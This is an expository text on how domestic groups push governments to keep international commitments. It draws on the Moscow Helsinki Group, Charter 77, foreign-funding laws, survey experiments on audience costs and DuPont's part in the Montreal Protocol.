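On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few fellow dissidents announced that they had founded a group, which became known as the Moscow Helsinki Group, to press their government to keep its Helsinki promises. They made the announcement at a press conference for Western journalists, and their first statement gave the founders' names and addresses, according to the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *A Thematic Survey of the Documents of the Moscow Helsinki Group* (1981). They met in the apartment of Andrei Sakharov, the nuclear physicist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize the year before. His wife, Elena Bonner, was a founding member.

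In its founding declaration, which appears in A Chronicle of Current Events' *New “Helsinki Group” Association, 1976* (2017), the group hoped that the Final Act's official follow-up meetings would take its information into account. It also asked people in the other signatory states to form their own groups.

Soviet citizens brought the group their complaints, and members checked what they could and wrote it up. They produced 195 numbered documents in just over six years. *Moscow Helsinki Group, 1976-1982* (A Chronicle of Current Events, 2021) lists, among others, reports on people refused permission to emigrate, on religious believers and on the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported from their homeland in 1944. In spring 1977 the group prepared a summary for the Belgrade meeting.

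The group addressed its documents to all 35 signatories, but the authorities intercepted its letters to the embassies. The Moscow Times' *On This Day in 1976 the Moscow Helsinki Group Was Founded* (2025) quotes the late Lyudmila Alexeyeva, another founder, who recalled that the members began asking foreign correspondents to pass the material to newspapers and to their governments. She added, "And they did." Western radio stations then broadcast some of it back to Soviet listeners in Russian.

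The Soviet dissident movement predated the Final Act. Dissidents had been compiling an underground bulletin of abuses since 1968, and earlier groups had appealed to the Soviet constitution and to the United Nations. In 1976 they had a new text to appeal to, one that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had signed in front of the world and presented as a triumph. Dissidents could now offer to help the government keep its word, which made prosecuting them as enemies of the state awkward but still quite possible.

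### The network spreads

Within a year of the Moscow group's first press conference, activists had founded sister groups in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In Czechoslovakia a broader movement, Charter 77, published its founding statement in January 1977 with more than 240 signatures. Its first spokesmen were the playwright Václav Havel, the philosopher Jan Patočka and the former foreign minister Jiří Hájek.

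Charter 77 relied on the Final Act but also quoted the two United Nations covenants on human rights, binding treaties that had taken effect in Czechoslovakia in March 1976 and that the government had printed in its register of laws. Principle VII of the Final Act referred to the covenants, so the promises reinforced one another, and it is hard to say how much the non-binding Final Act would have achieved by itself. But the covenants alone would have given Czech dissidents no scheduled meeting at which Western diplomats could take up their cases.

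Within the American government, Congress was the first to help. Millicent Fenwick, a Republican member of the House of Representatives, met dissidents and would-be emigrants in the Soviet Union soon after the Helsinki summit. At her urging and over the State Department's objections, Congress set up the US Helsinki Commission in 1976 to monitor compliance with the Final Act. The commission translated and published the Moscow group's documents, held hearings and sent members to the follow-up meetings. A private American group, Helsinki Watch, followed in 1978 and later grew into Human Rights Watch. In 1982 national committees formed the International Helsinki Federation, which RFE/RL says was partly a response to an appeal from Sakharov.

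The follow-up meetings gave all these groups an audience. At Belgrade, from October 1977 to March 1978, the American ambassador Arthur Goldberg broke with diplomatic custom by naming individual prisoners. But the meeting's closing statement was short and did not mention human rights, because every participant had to agree to it. A longer meeting in Madrid, from 1980 to 1983, produced some new commitments on religion and trade unions. In Vienna, where talks ended in January 1989, governments, including a Soviet Union now led by Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to answer one another's questions about particular cases.

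The Moscow group illustrates all four of Keck and Sikkink's methods. Its documents supplied information, prisoners such as Orlov became symbols, Western diplomats provided leverage, and the Belgrade meeting was an opportunity to hold the Soviet Union accountable. The Final Act had at least this much effect of its own, since without it there would have been no such meeting and probably no US commission to prepare for it.

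### Arrests and closure

The KGB, the Soviet security service, watched the group from the start. The Bukovsky Archive's *How to halt Helsinki Groups* lists, among other files, a report of November 1976 on the groups' "anti-Soviet goals" and a memorandum of 20 January 1977 on how to stop them. The KGB arrested Alexander Ginzburg and Orlov in the first half of February and Anatoly Shcharansky in March.

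By the day President Jimmy Carter took office, the KGB was already planning to stop the groups. Critics complained that his public sympathy for dissidents, including a letter to Sakharov in February 1977, had provoked the arrests. His support may have made Soviet leaders less willing to back down, but it did not turn them against the groups.

Soviet officials cared what foreigners thought. The KGB reported to the party leadership on how the US embassy and foreign correspondents had reacted to Shcharansky's arrest. The Bukovsky Archive records another memorandum, dated 1 April 1978, which recommended delaying the trials of Orlov, Ginzburg and Shcharansky until a politically suitable time. The Belgrade meeting had closed three weeks earlier, and all three trials took place between May and July. Orlov received seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. Foreign attention may have influenced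 when the trials were held, but it didn't prevent the convictions.

It also gave prosecutors an accusation to use. They charged Shcharansky, who had often interpreted for the group with foreign journalists, with spying for the United States. By the end of 1981 only three members in the Soviet Union were still free. One of them, the lawyer Sophia Kalistratova, was 75 when prosecutors charged her in September 1982. The three announced in the group's last document (A Chronicle of Current Events, *MHG 195, Sept ’82*, 2021) that the group could not continue. They explained that the main evidence against Kalistratova was the group's documents 69 to 181, which recorded violations.

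The sister groups fared no better. Several members of the Ukrainian group, including the poet Vasyl Stus, died in custody in the mid-1980s. Anatoly Marchenko, a founder of the Moscow group, died in prison in December 1986 after a long hunger strike. The Final Act failed if judged only by whether the Soviet government treated its critics better in the seven years after Helsinki.

Emigration followed a similar course. About 13,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1975 and about 51,000 in 1979, but fewer than 1,000 left in 1984. The Final Act did not change in those years, but relations with the United States deteriorated badly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet leaders seem to have let people leave when they wanted something from Washington and stopped when they no longer expected to get it.

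### Did the accords help end communist rule?

Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Thomas (2001) argues in *The Helsinki Effect* that the norms in the Final Act contributed directly to these changes. They changed what East and West negotiated about, and they gave scattered opponents of communist rule a common platform. Strikers, Catholics, writers and national minorities disagreed about a great deal, but all could demand rights that their governments had publicly accepted. Communist leaders wanted trade with the West and its respect, and the norms meant that repression put both at greater risk. In Thomas's account, the same pressures later encouraged the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to loosen political controls as well as reform the economy.

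Snyder (2011), in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, focuses on the network that linked Soviet and East European monitors with Western campaigners, legislators and diplomats, and that made human rights a central part of East-West diplomacy. The network gained influence as it won supporters in high office. Bloed (2023), in *Book review Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, assumes that the conference itself helped end the Cold War, and reads Snyder as arguing that this activism also played an important part. At the Vienna meeting, for example, the Soviet government asked to host a human rights conference in Moscow, and the United States and Britain agreed only after Soviet authorities had freed many political prisoners and let more people emigrate.

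Other scholars think that human rights had much less to do with it. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth stress economic decline. Soviet growth had slowed since the 1970s, military spending was a heavy burden, and the price of oil, the country's main export, collapsed in 1986. In *Uncivil Society* (2009), the historian Stephen Kotkin argues that outside Poland there was hardly any organised opposition to bring communism down. The ruling establishments had borrowed heavily from Western banks, could not sell enough abroad to repay them, and lost the will to govern. Archie Brown, a biographer of Gorbachev, emphasises Gorbachev's own role. Brown argues that another leader could have kept the system going for years, and that Gorbachev refused to send troops to save the governments of Eastern Europe.

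A rough comparison of five countries where communists lost power between 1989 and 1992 helps to sort these claims.

| Country | Signed the Final Act? | Organised opposition before 1989 | Heavy foreign debt in 1989? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Yes | Mass movement | Yes |
| Hungary | Yes | Small circles | Yes |
| Czechoslovakia | Yes | Small but prominent | No |
| Romania | Yes | Almost none | No, nearly all repaid |
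| Albania | No | None | No |

Albania's rulers boycotted Helsinki and fell anyway, so the accords were not necessary for the end of communist rule. Debt was not necessary either, since Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power within months of paying off Romania's loans, which he had done by imposing years of hunger and cold on Romanians. Gorbachev's restraint explains the fall of communist rule in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia well, because their governments had always depended on the threat of Soviet troops. Romania and Albania were largely outside Moscow's control, but their people could see what had happened in nearby countries.

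This comparison does not settle why Gorbachev reformed, the question on which Thomas and Snyder have their best case. Economic decline and human rights pressure, usually presented as rival explanations, may have worked together. A Soviet leader with a booming economy could have ignored Western complaints about prisoners. Gorbachev needed arms cuts, credit and technology, and Western governments had spent a decade telling Moscow that better relations depended partly on how it treated people like Orlov and Sakharov. Keck and Sikkink likewise expect leverage to work only on a government that wants something. If this is right, Gorbachev had to bargain because the Soviet economy was weak, and the bargain included human rights partly because of the Helsinki network.

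A single case is not enough to measure how much the monitoring groups added. The Jackson-Vanik amendment had linked US trade to Soviet emigration in January 1975, before any country signed the Final Act, and Congress would probably have kept pressing Moscow about emigration without the Final Act. Gorbachev also had his own reasons to free Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986, since he wanted the support of educated people against officials who resisted reform.

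The accords had a more visible influence on who took over in Czechoslovakia. Signatories of Charter 77 led the movement that negotiated with the government in November 1989, and Havel was president by the end of the year. The Charter had only about 1,900 signatories after thirteen years, in a country of 15 million, so its size did not bring down the government. But when the government lost the will to resist, people at home and abroad already knew these opponents.

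Helsinki is a qualified success for the domestic constituency model. A non-binding promise led people to form monitoring groups that would not have existed in that form without it, and it gave foreign governments a regular occasion to use the groups' findings. For ten years the Soviet government punished the monitors and mostly went on as before. Treatment improved when a new leader needed something from the West, so it may never improve in a country whose leaders need nothing from abroad.

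### When allies choose the cause

Domestic groups compete for foreign attention, and need alone does not decide who gets it. In *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005), Clifford Bob compared movements that won support abroad with similar ones that didn't. The Ogoni, a small people in Nigeria's oil-producing delta, first appealed to Western organisations as an ethnic minority seeking autonomy and got little response. They attracted much more interest after they centred their campaign on oil pollution and Shell's conduct. Neighbouring peoples with comparable grievances remained almost unknown.

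The Moscow group had a similar experience. It wrote about Jews who wanted to emigrate and about Crimean Tatars, but Soviet Jews had many well-organised supporters in the United States, while the Tatars had few. Western governments constantly raised Jewish emigration. The Soviet authorities did not allow the Tatars to return to Crimea in large numbers until the end of the 1980s.

*Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) describes campaigns that international organisations started before recruiting local activists to support them. Such campaigns may still help people, but their organisers are less directly accountable to those people. In the early 1990s some American legislators proposed banning imports made by children. Hafner-Burton and Ron note that Bangladesh usually got little attention in Washington but briefly became prominent there because its garment industry employed many children and sold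 to the United States. Factory owners dismissed an estimated 50,000 children before the bill came to a vote. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, later reported that some of them had moved to more dangerous work, such as breaking stones.

### Defiance

Criticism from abroad can also make a government more stubborn. Giving in would make it look weak, and foreign support allows it to portray its opponents as traitors. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Hafner-Burton examined naming and shaming in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. Governments that were publicly criticized often improved political rights afterwards, for instance by holding elections, but they seldom stopped political killings and torture, and some used more violence. Some may not have controlled the police and soldiers responsible, while others seem to have used terror to offset the political freedoms they had granted.

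These results are hard to interpret because campaigners criticise governments when things are bad or getting worse, so abuses could rise after criticism without the criticism having caused it. It probably also matters who is criticising. A government can dismiss a rival's complaint as hostility more easily than an ally's, and several experiments have found that citizens may rally behind leaders whom foreigners criticise.

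### Laws against foreign funding

A government can also interrupt the boomerang before local groups reach allies abroad. The Soviet Union did this by imprisoning the monitors. Many governments now do it less conspicuously, by restricting the money that local groups may receive from foreign donors. Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash found in *Hands Off My Regime!* (2016) that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries had adopted such laws between 1993 and 2012. Governments were more likely to do so after competitive elections in countries that received a lot of aid. This is indirect evidence that they took local groups seriously and worried that those groups could help their opponents.

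Ethiopia went further than most countries in restricting foreign funding. After a disputed election in 2005 and the violence that followed, parliament passed a law in 2009 that barred organisations from working on human rights if more than 10 per cent of their money came from abroad. Few Ethiopians could afford to replace the lost donations. The Ethiopian Human Rights Council closed nine of its twelve offices, according to Amnesty International, and Dupuy and colleagues found that most local human rights groups disappeared or switched to other work. A new government repealed the law in 2019.

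According to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Moscow Helsinki Group*, former dissidents in Moscow refounded their group in 1989, and Alexeyeva, who had returned from emigration, turned it into an active human rights organisation after 1996. In 2012 Russia required organisations that received foreign money and engaged in loosely defined political activity to register as "foreign agents", a phrase that to many Russians means spies. The group gave up foreign funding to avoid the label. That protected it for a decade, until a Moscow court dissolved it in January 2023 on the grounds that it had worked outside the region where it was registered.

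Governments defend these laws by saying that voters have a right to know who pays for political campaigns. The argument has some force, since many democracies ban foreign donations to candidates and the United States has required agents of foreign governments to register since 1938. But a group can still work if it has to disclose its donors, whereas the Ethiopian law took away groups' income. Georgia's law of 2024 required organisations that got more than 20 per cent of their funding from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". That label can scare off witnesses and supporters even when a group keeps its funding.

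*Silencing Their Critics* (2021), by Hannah Smidt and colleagues, examined whether government restrictions on local groups reduce criticism by international human rights organisations, which depend on those groups for evidence. Criticism increased when governments imposed only a few types of restriction, because local groups protested and found other ways to get information out, but it declined when governments combined many types. Enough restrictions can therefore cut off the evidence, so a fall in foreign criticism may be a sign that conditions have become worse.

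Donors could try to deter such laws by threatening to withhold aid. Dupuy and Prakash found that bilateral aid fell by about 32 per cent in the years after a government adopted one. They suspect donors cut aid mainly because they had lost the local organisations through which they delivered it, rather than to punish the government. Donors can also leave for reasons unrelated to the recipient. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, and groups in many countries lost their funding without their own governments having to pass a law.

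## Voters and broken international commitments

Campaign groups can lose foreign allies and funding, but elected governments must eventually face voters. Most voters gain little from any particular treaty, so they are not a domestic compliance constituency. They may still dislike a leader who breaks the country's commitments. Political scientists call the support a leader loses at home by making a commitment and then breaking it an audience cost.

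James Fearon developed the idea in 1994 to explain why governments believe each other's threats. A leader who threatens war and then backs down gives opponents at home a chance to complain that the country has lost its credibility. Leaders who expect such complaints will bluff less often, so foreign governments can take their threats more seriously. Other scholars later applied this reasoning to treaties. If a government would lose votes by breaking a treaty, it has a reason to comply even when no other state would retaliate.

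### Broken promises and unpopular policies

When a government misses a climate target, some voters object because it broke a promise, and others because they wanted lower emissions. Only the first objection creates an audience cost. Suppose 55 per cent of voters approve of a government that cuts emissions, 40 per cent approve of one that makes no cut and never promised any, and 30 per cent approve of one that promises a cut and doesn't make it. The third government is 25 points less popular than the first. It loses 15 of those points for not cutting emissions and 10 for breaking its promise, so the audience cost is 10 points.

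A poll taken after a real breach would show the 30 per cent but not the other two figures. Researchers therefore use survey experiments, in which they randomly assign each respondent one of two versions of a story, one where the leader made a promise and one where the leader did not. The two groups should be alike on average in age, party and opinions, so any large difference in approval probably comes from the promise. This works only if the two versions differ in nothing else that matters to respondents.

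Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used a survey experiment to provide the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. Respondents read that one country had invaded another and that the US president had stayed out. In one version, the president had first threatened to use force. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, reports that disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher among respondents who read about the threat. Tomz also found that audience costs grew with the level of escalation.

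Chaudoin points out that a threat is itself a policy. People who oppose war may disapprove of a president who threatens one, whether or not the president follows through. The 16 points may therefore include some disapproval of the threat as well as of the broken promise.

### Torture and international law

Geoffrey Wallace ran a survey experiment on torture in 2013. Americans read about officials who wanted to interrogate captured fighters by causing them severe pain. Those who also read that this would violate international law were about 6 percentage points less likely to support torture, according to *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*, Chilton and Linos's 2021 review of such experiments. Opinion shifted more when respondents read that the rules were precise.

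Wallace asked people about torture, not about a leader who had broken a promise, so the 6 points are not strictly an audience cost. Respondents may have treated the law as evidence that torture is wrong. Adam Chilton examined this in an experiment on solitary confinement in American prisons. Support for reform rose by 4 points when respondents read that the practice violated treaties the United States had signed. They also became more likely to think that American prisons fell short of international standards, which fits Simmons's argument that treaties make people notice a gap between their rights and their treatment. There was no sign that they cared more about honouring commitments.

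The effect on torture is also fragile. Chilton and Mila Versteeg ran an experiment much like Wallace's and found a shift of only 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Many respondents may already have known that torture is illegal and so learned nothing new from the sentence about the law. If so, the experiment underestimates how much the law has changed opinion over the years, but it also suggests that campaigners gain little by repeating a well-known rule.

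### People with firm views on trade

Chaudoin's own experiment kept the policy the same for all respondents and also asked what they thought of it. They read about a fictional American company losing customers to a cheaper European rival, and about a president who restricted imports to protect the American company. Some also read that the restrictions violated free trade agreements and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization. This added information reduced approval of the president from 68.8 to 58.0 per cent.

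Later in the survey, Chaudoin asked whether the government should encourage or discourage international trade. Approval of the president varied with the answer.

| Respondent's view of trade | Approval, agreement not mentioned | Approval, agreement broken | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage it | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 |
| Discourage it | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 |
| Neither | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 |

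Chaudoin concludes that a broken agreement matters mainly to people who have no firm view on the policy. Supporters of free trade already had a reason to dislike the restrictions, and opponents of free trade liked the restrictions too much to care about the agreement. In a follow-up survey, Chaudoin first reminded some respondents of unemployment and cheap foreign labour. The broken agreement lowered approval by only 2.4 points among them, compared with about 10 among the others.

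The evidence for this is only suggestive. The 14-point drop was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the smaller drops could be real effects that the survey was too small to detect. People with no view of trade were also easy to sway. Their approval fell by 7.6 points when they read only a vague argument that the restrictions would do more harm than good, and the difference between this and the 14-point drop could be due to chance.

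Another follow-up gave about 500 people different reasons for respecting the agreement. Approval fell by 10 to 12 points whether respondents read that the president was going back on America's word, that Europe would retaliate or that the restrictions were illegal. The effect of the broken promise narrowly missed statistical significance, while the other two were significant. Some apparent anger at a broken promise may therefore be fear of its consequences. Voters have less reason for that fear when retaliation is unlikely, as with most human rights treaties.

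If Chaudoin is right, audience costs and domestic constituencies work through different people. The steelworkers and forest owners in Dai's argument hold firm views because they have a lot at stake, so a broken promise should hardly change their minds. It should have more effect on people with no stake, who are also the least likely to follow the issue.

### Foreign criticism and the Paris Agreement

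Voters may care more about a broken promise if other countries complain about it, or they may rally behind their government. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz tested both possibilities in four experiments on American adults. In the first, 2,884 people imagined that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement in 2021 and pledged to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25 per cent. Each person then read that the government had passed either no new laws, laws that would cut emissions by 5 per cent, or laws that would cut them by the promised 25 per cent. Half also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed.

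| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17% | 16% |
| 5 per cent cut | 64% | 42% |
| 25 per cent cut, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Without foreign criticism, a government that had promised a 25 per cent cut could win most of the available approval by cutting 5 per cent. Making the full cut raised approval by only 9 more points. Foreign criticism reduced support for the 5 per cent cut by about a third. It had almost no effect on approval of a government that kept its promise, or of one that did nothing, since few people approved of that government anyway.

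Tingley and Tomz calculate that criticism raised the reward for full rather than partial compliance from 9 points to about 30. This assumes that other countries criticise the United States only if it breaks its pledge. If they criticised it regardless, the reward would be 70 − 42 = 28 points, so the result hardly depends on this assumption. The result also held in both parties, although the government lost 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans when it was criticised for the partial cut.

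This is encouraging for the Paris Agreement, because many governments do something about emissions but less than they promised. Still, the experiment does not isolate an audience cost. Every respondent read that the government had made a pledge, so none judged the same 5 per cent cut without one. The critics also complained that the United States had done very little, as well as that it had broken its promise, and respondents may have reacted mainly to how little it had done.

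Governments can reduce the damage from criticism by responding to it. In the second experiment, the American government said the other countries were right, apologised and promised to do more. The damage to approval of the 5 per cent cut shrank from 22 points to 8. In the third, it accused other countries of meddling in American affairs and trying to hurt the United States. This left about 16 points of damage and backfired among Democrats.

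A government can apologize very easily in the short term, so the second result is bad news for anyone relying on criticism to enforce climate pledges. Tingley and Tomz did not test whether voters would accept a second apology after several more years without progress. In *Smoke and Mirrors* (2022), Julia Morse and Tyler Pratt tested excuses for other governments' violations of international law. They found that leaders can also avert disapproval by reframing a breach, as Casler and colleagues note.

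The fourth experiment varied who did the criticising. Criticism from America's allies was no more persuasive than criticism from other countries, although studies of human rights have usually found that governments respond better to criticism from friends. Allies may have had no advantage here because even an unfriendly country has a legitimate reason to complain about emissions.

### Pledges and votes

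Casler and colleagues tested whether candidates lose votes for rejecting an international commitment even without foreign criticism. In late 2022, they asked 2,013 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary presidential candidates, ten times each. The candidates differed at random in twelve respects, including party, age, race and their positions on tax, health care and immigration. Respondents had read that the United States had pledged to cut emissions by 65 per cent by 2035. Some candidates promised to meet the pledge in order to avert the worst effects of climate change, while others rejected it to keep fossil fuel energy cheap.

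Candidates who rejected the pledge lost 6 percentage points of the vote, more than for any position on health care or immigration. Only a plan to cut taxes just for high earners was more damaging, at 16 points. The loss was 13 points among Democrats, while Republicans slightly preferred candidates who rejected the pledge. In contests between a Democrat and a Republican, Democratic respondents chose their own party's candidate 67 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of the time when that candidate rejected the pledge. The issue therefore seems most likely to decide a Democratic primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party.

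These candidates disagreed about energy prices and climate change as well as about keeping a promise, so the 6 points reflect dislike of both the policy and the breach. In a second experiment, 1,232 people read about a president who had inherited a climate pledge. When the president's policies prevented the country from meeting the pledge, average approval was 0.45 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly two steps on the five-point scale that respondents used. This result has the same problem, because the president who missed the target also had a worse climate policy, which many respondents would have disliked even without a pledge.

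A third experiment, with about 2,000 people in 2024, came closer to separating the two. Everyone read that a president had supported electric cars, wind turbines and solar panels after the country pledged to halve its emissions. Half also read that independent monitors said these policies made the country much more likely to reach its goal. The added information raised approval by 0.037, or about a seventh of a step.

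Casler and colleagues take this as evidence that voters value a kept pledge in itself. The effect is statistically significant but only about a twelfth as large as in the second experiment. The two are not strictly comparable, because nobody in the third experiment read that the president had broken a promise, and people may punish a broken promise more than they reward a kept one. But the added sentence also told respondents that the policies were working, which they could welcome without caring about the pledge. The large effects in the first two experiments are therefore probably due mostly to climate policy.

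Republicans reacted differently in the first two experiments. They did not punish a candidate who rejected the pledge in order to keep energy cheap, but they disapproved somewhat of a president who simply failed to meet it. They may dislike broken promises until they learn what keeping them would cost. In a real campaign, opponents of a climate pledge would make sure voters heard about energy prices.

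### When international law backfires

Most of this research comes from the United States, and several experiments elsewhere have given less encouraging results. Kevin Cope and Charles Crabtree surveyed about 1,300 people in Turkey about a proposal to start sending refugees back. Turkey hosted more refugees than any other country at the time. Reading that international law required Turkey to host refugees reduced support for hosting them by about 6 percentage points. The backlash came mainly from less educated supporters of the ruling party.

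Yonatan Lupu and Wallace asked people in three countries about a government that violated human rights law while repressing an opposition group. Learning of the violation reduced support for the government by 8 points in India, made no difference in Argentina, and increased support by 4 points in Israel.

Chilton and Linos suggest that backlash occurs where international law is already a prominent political issue and popular nationalist leaders oppose it. This explanation fits Turkey and Israel, but Chilton and Linos proposed it after seeing the results, and two countries are too few to test it. If the explanation is right, when campaigners publicize a commitment so that voters will notice a breach, a nationalist leader can use the same publicity to portray the commitment as foreign interference.

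### From survey answers to policy

In a survey experiment, the researcher tells respondents about a broken promise, but voters outside the experiment need a source they can trust. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, because otherwise the public has no reliable way to learn how a leader's foreign policy has turned out. Even with a free press, people who take little interest in politics may miss the news. Tingley and Tomz accept that their results show how citizens would react if they heard foreign criticism, and that the actual effect will depend on how many hear it.

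Casler and colleagues tried to show that the Paris Agreement makes breaches easier to follow. They examined about 95,000 short television news clips from 2009 to 2020 that mentioned climate change, mostly from American channels. Clips that also mentioned Paris were 10 percentage points more likely to contain words such as "target", "pledge" or "fail", which the researchers took to mean that a commentator was discussing whether a country was on track. But the method is crude. One of their examples is a clip about President Donald Trump "making good on his campaign promise" to leave the agreement, which they counted because it contains the word "promise".

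That clip also points to a problem with applying audience costs to treaties. Trump kept a promise to his own supporters by breaking a commitment that Barack Obama had made, so they had little reason to think less of him for it. Governments often inherit treaties from opponents, and their voters may see leaving one as consistent.

Chilton and Linos doubt that shifts in public opinion change policy. International law moves survey answers by 4 to 20 points in most American studies, but the issue may not matter enough to voters for politicians to worry about it. Raising support for a policy from 20 to 30 per cent may also do little to persuade a government to adopt it. They find little direct evidence on whether governments respond.

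A rough calculation shows how much smaller an experimental effect could be in an election. In Tingley and Tomz's experiment, foreign criticism lowered approval of the government by 22 points. If only 15 per cent of voters heard the criticism and reacted as the respondents did, approval would fall by 22 × 0.15 = 3.3 points. If one in five of the people who changed their minds also changed their vote, the government would lose about 0.7 per cent of the electorate, which could still decide a close election. The 15 per cent and the one in five are invented. But people who follow the news closely enough to hear the criticism probably have firmer opinions than average, so Chaudoin's results suggest that the true loss could be smaller.

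The experiment with pairs of candidates partly addresses the objection that voters weigh many issues, because it showed respondents the pledge alongside eleven other characteristics. But it gave every characteristic equal prominence, while in a real election voters might hear a lot about immigration and almost nothing about a climate target.

Public opinion can nevertheless influence politicians before any voter has punished them. In *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies*, Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo gave members of the Israeli parliament a hypothetical security crisis and varied what they read about public opinion. The legislators were more willing to use force when the public supported it, and they expected serious political damage if they defied the public. War is much more prominent than most treaties, so politicians might worry less about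 public opinion on emissions or prison conditions.

Some legislators also care about international law for its own sake. Burcu Bayram asked members of the German parliament about an economic plan that would reduce unemployment but violate treaties Germany had signed, and about an environmental treaty that would be expensive to keep. Those who felt most obligated to follow international law reacted most strongly to a possible violation, and they came from across the political spectrum. Such politicians may keep a commitment that voters have forgotten, for reasons largely unrelated to audience costs.

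A politician who doesn't feel this obligation may still fear that a rival will publicise a breach at the next election, but the fear is reasonable only if some rival expects to gain by doing so. A Democrat who abandons a climate pledge can expect an attack in the next primary, while a Republican has much less to fear because rivals in a Republican primary would gain few votes by defending the pledge.

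## Companies that profit from compliance

Some companies earn more when their government keeps its international commitments, because the rules raise competitors' costs and create demand for new products. Business lobbies often oppose international rules because they raise costs, but the companies that profit from them are a strong domestic constituency for compliance. They may have millions of dollars at stake in a treaty that most voters hardly notice, they can afford lobbyists and lawyers, and they notice a breach as soon as it costs them sales.

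### How a rule can raise profits

A company can gain from compliance in three ways. It may sell what the rule requires. Makers of chimney filters do this under an acid rain treaty, and firms that test AI systems would do so if governments made such tests compulsory. A company may also already meet the rule while its rivals do not. Or it may have to meet the rule abroad and want its own government to impose it on competitors at home. A carmaker that exports to a country with strict exhaust limits has to develop clean engines, while a rival that sells only at home can keep making dirty ones.

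Kennard argues in *The Enemy of My Enemy* that companies may back climate rules that raise their own costs because the rules shift market share towards firms that can adjust cheaply. A textbook calculation, simpler than Kennard's model, illustrates this. Two companies make the same product at a cost of 40 per unit, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. If each chooses its most profitable output given the other's, each sells 20 units and earns a profit of 400. A new rule then adds 2 to the first company's unit cost and 14 to the second's. The first now sells about 23 units and its profit rises to about 544, while the second's profit falls to about 128. In this example, a company gains whenever the rule raises its rival's unit cost by more than twice as much as its own.

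If the rival is a foreign firm that the rule doesn't apply to, the first company's profit falls to about 348. A company that supports a rule at home therefore has good reason to demand that the rule also cover imports.

### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 two chemists suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams, could destroy the ozone layer. The American company DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont asked Congress to put off regulation for two or three years while scientists investigated. The company also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

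The United States banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s over DuPont's objections, while European producers kept selling them. American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market as a result. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist them. The threat of regulation soon receded, and DuPont stopped its research on substitutes.

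British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986, after an internal review of the science, DuPont supported an international cap on CFC production. It still opposed rapid cuts, but it accepted the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut, because it preferred the treaty to stricter rules in the United States alone. In March 1988, within a week of a report that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

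The protocol also protected companies that complied. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, and it included the threat of a ban on imports of goods made with CFCs. During the aerosol ban, American producers had seen the risks of complying without such protection.

### Did profit or regulation come first?

By the mid-1980s, CFCs were a cheap commodity with thin margins. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and that few companies had the skill and capital to make them. They conclude that DuPont supported regulation largely because it expected to profit. The substitutes eventually earned more than Freon, according to CNNMoney's *The ozone lesson* (2007).

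The expiry of DuPont's patents on CFCs probably doesn't explain why the company wanted to replace them. CFCs had been on sale since about 1930, when American patents lasted 17 years, so the original patents must have expired decades before DuPont changed its mind. The Greenpeace paper *Du Pont* quotes remarks from 1990 in which Mostafa Tolba, the former head of the UN Environment Programme, suggested a similar motive. DuPont officials denied it.

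In the other version, DuPont already had a substitute ready. According to Dialogue Earth, the company had patented a process for making one leading candidate, HFC-134a, in 1980, but it still had much work to do before it had a product that worked in millions of refrigerators. Ted Parson, a legal scholar who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, told Grist (2011) that the crucial advances came only after governments had agreed to the 50 per cent cut. He traced the rumour of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival. His description fits an article by Maxwell and Sanford Weiner, although in Maxwell and Briscoe's later account DuPont had made only limited progress by 1986.

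Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared the number of American patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes for CFCs with the number on air pollutants that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Patents on the substitutes increased by about 400 per cent after the Montreal Protocol, or by 135 per cent under a different method of comparison. The increase was gradual and became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had already had finished inventions to protect, they would probably have filed a burst of applications as soon as the protocol was signed.

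This is good evidence against a hidden breakthrough, but it doesn't fully separate the protocol's effect from that of the alarming science of the same years. Dugoua found a similar increase for substitutes that consumers never encountered, so consumer pressure is an unlikely cause. Companies could still have been responding to the prospect of stricter national laws.

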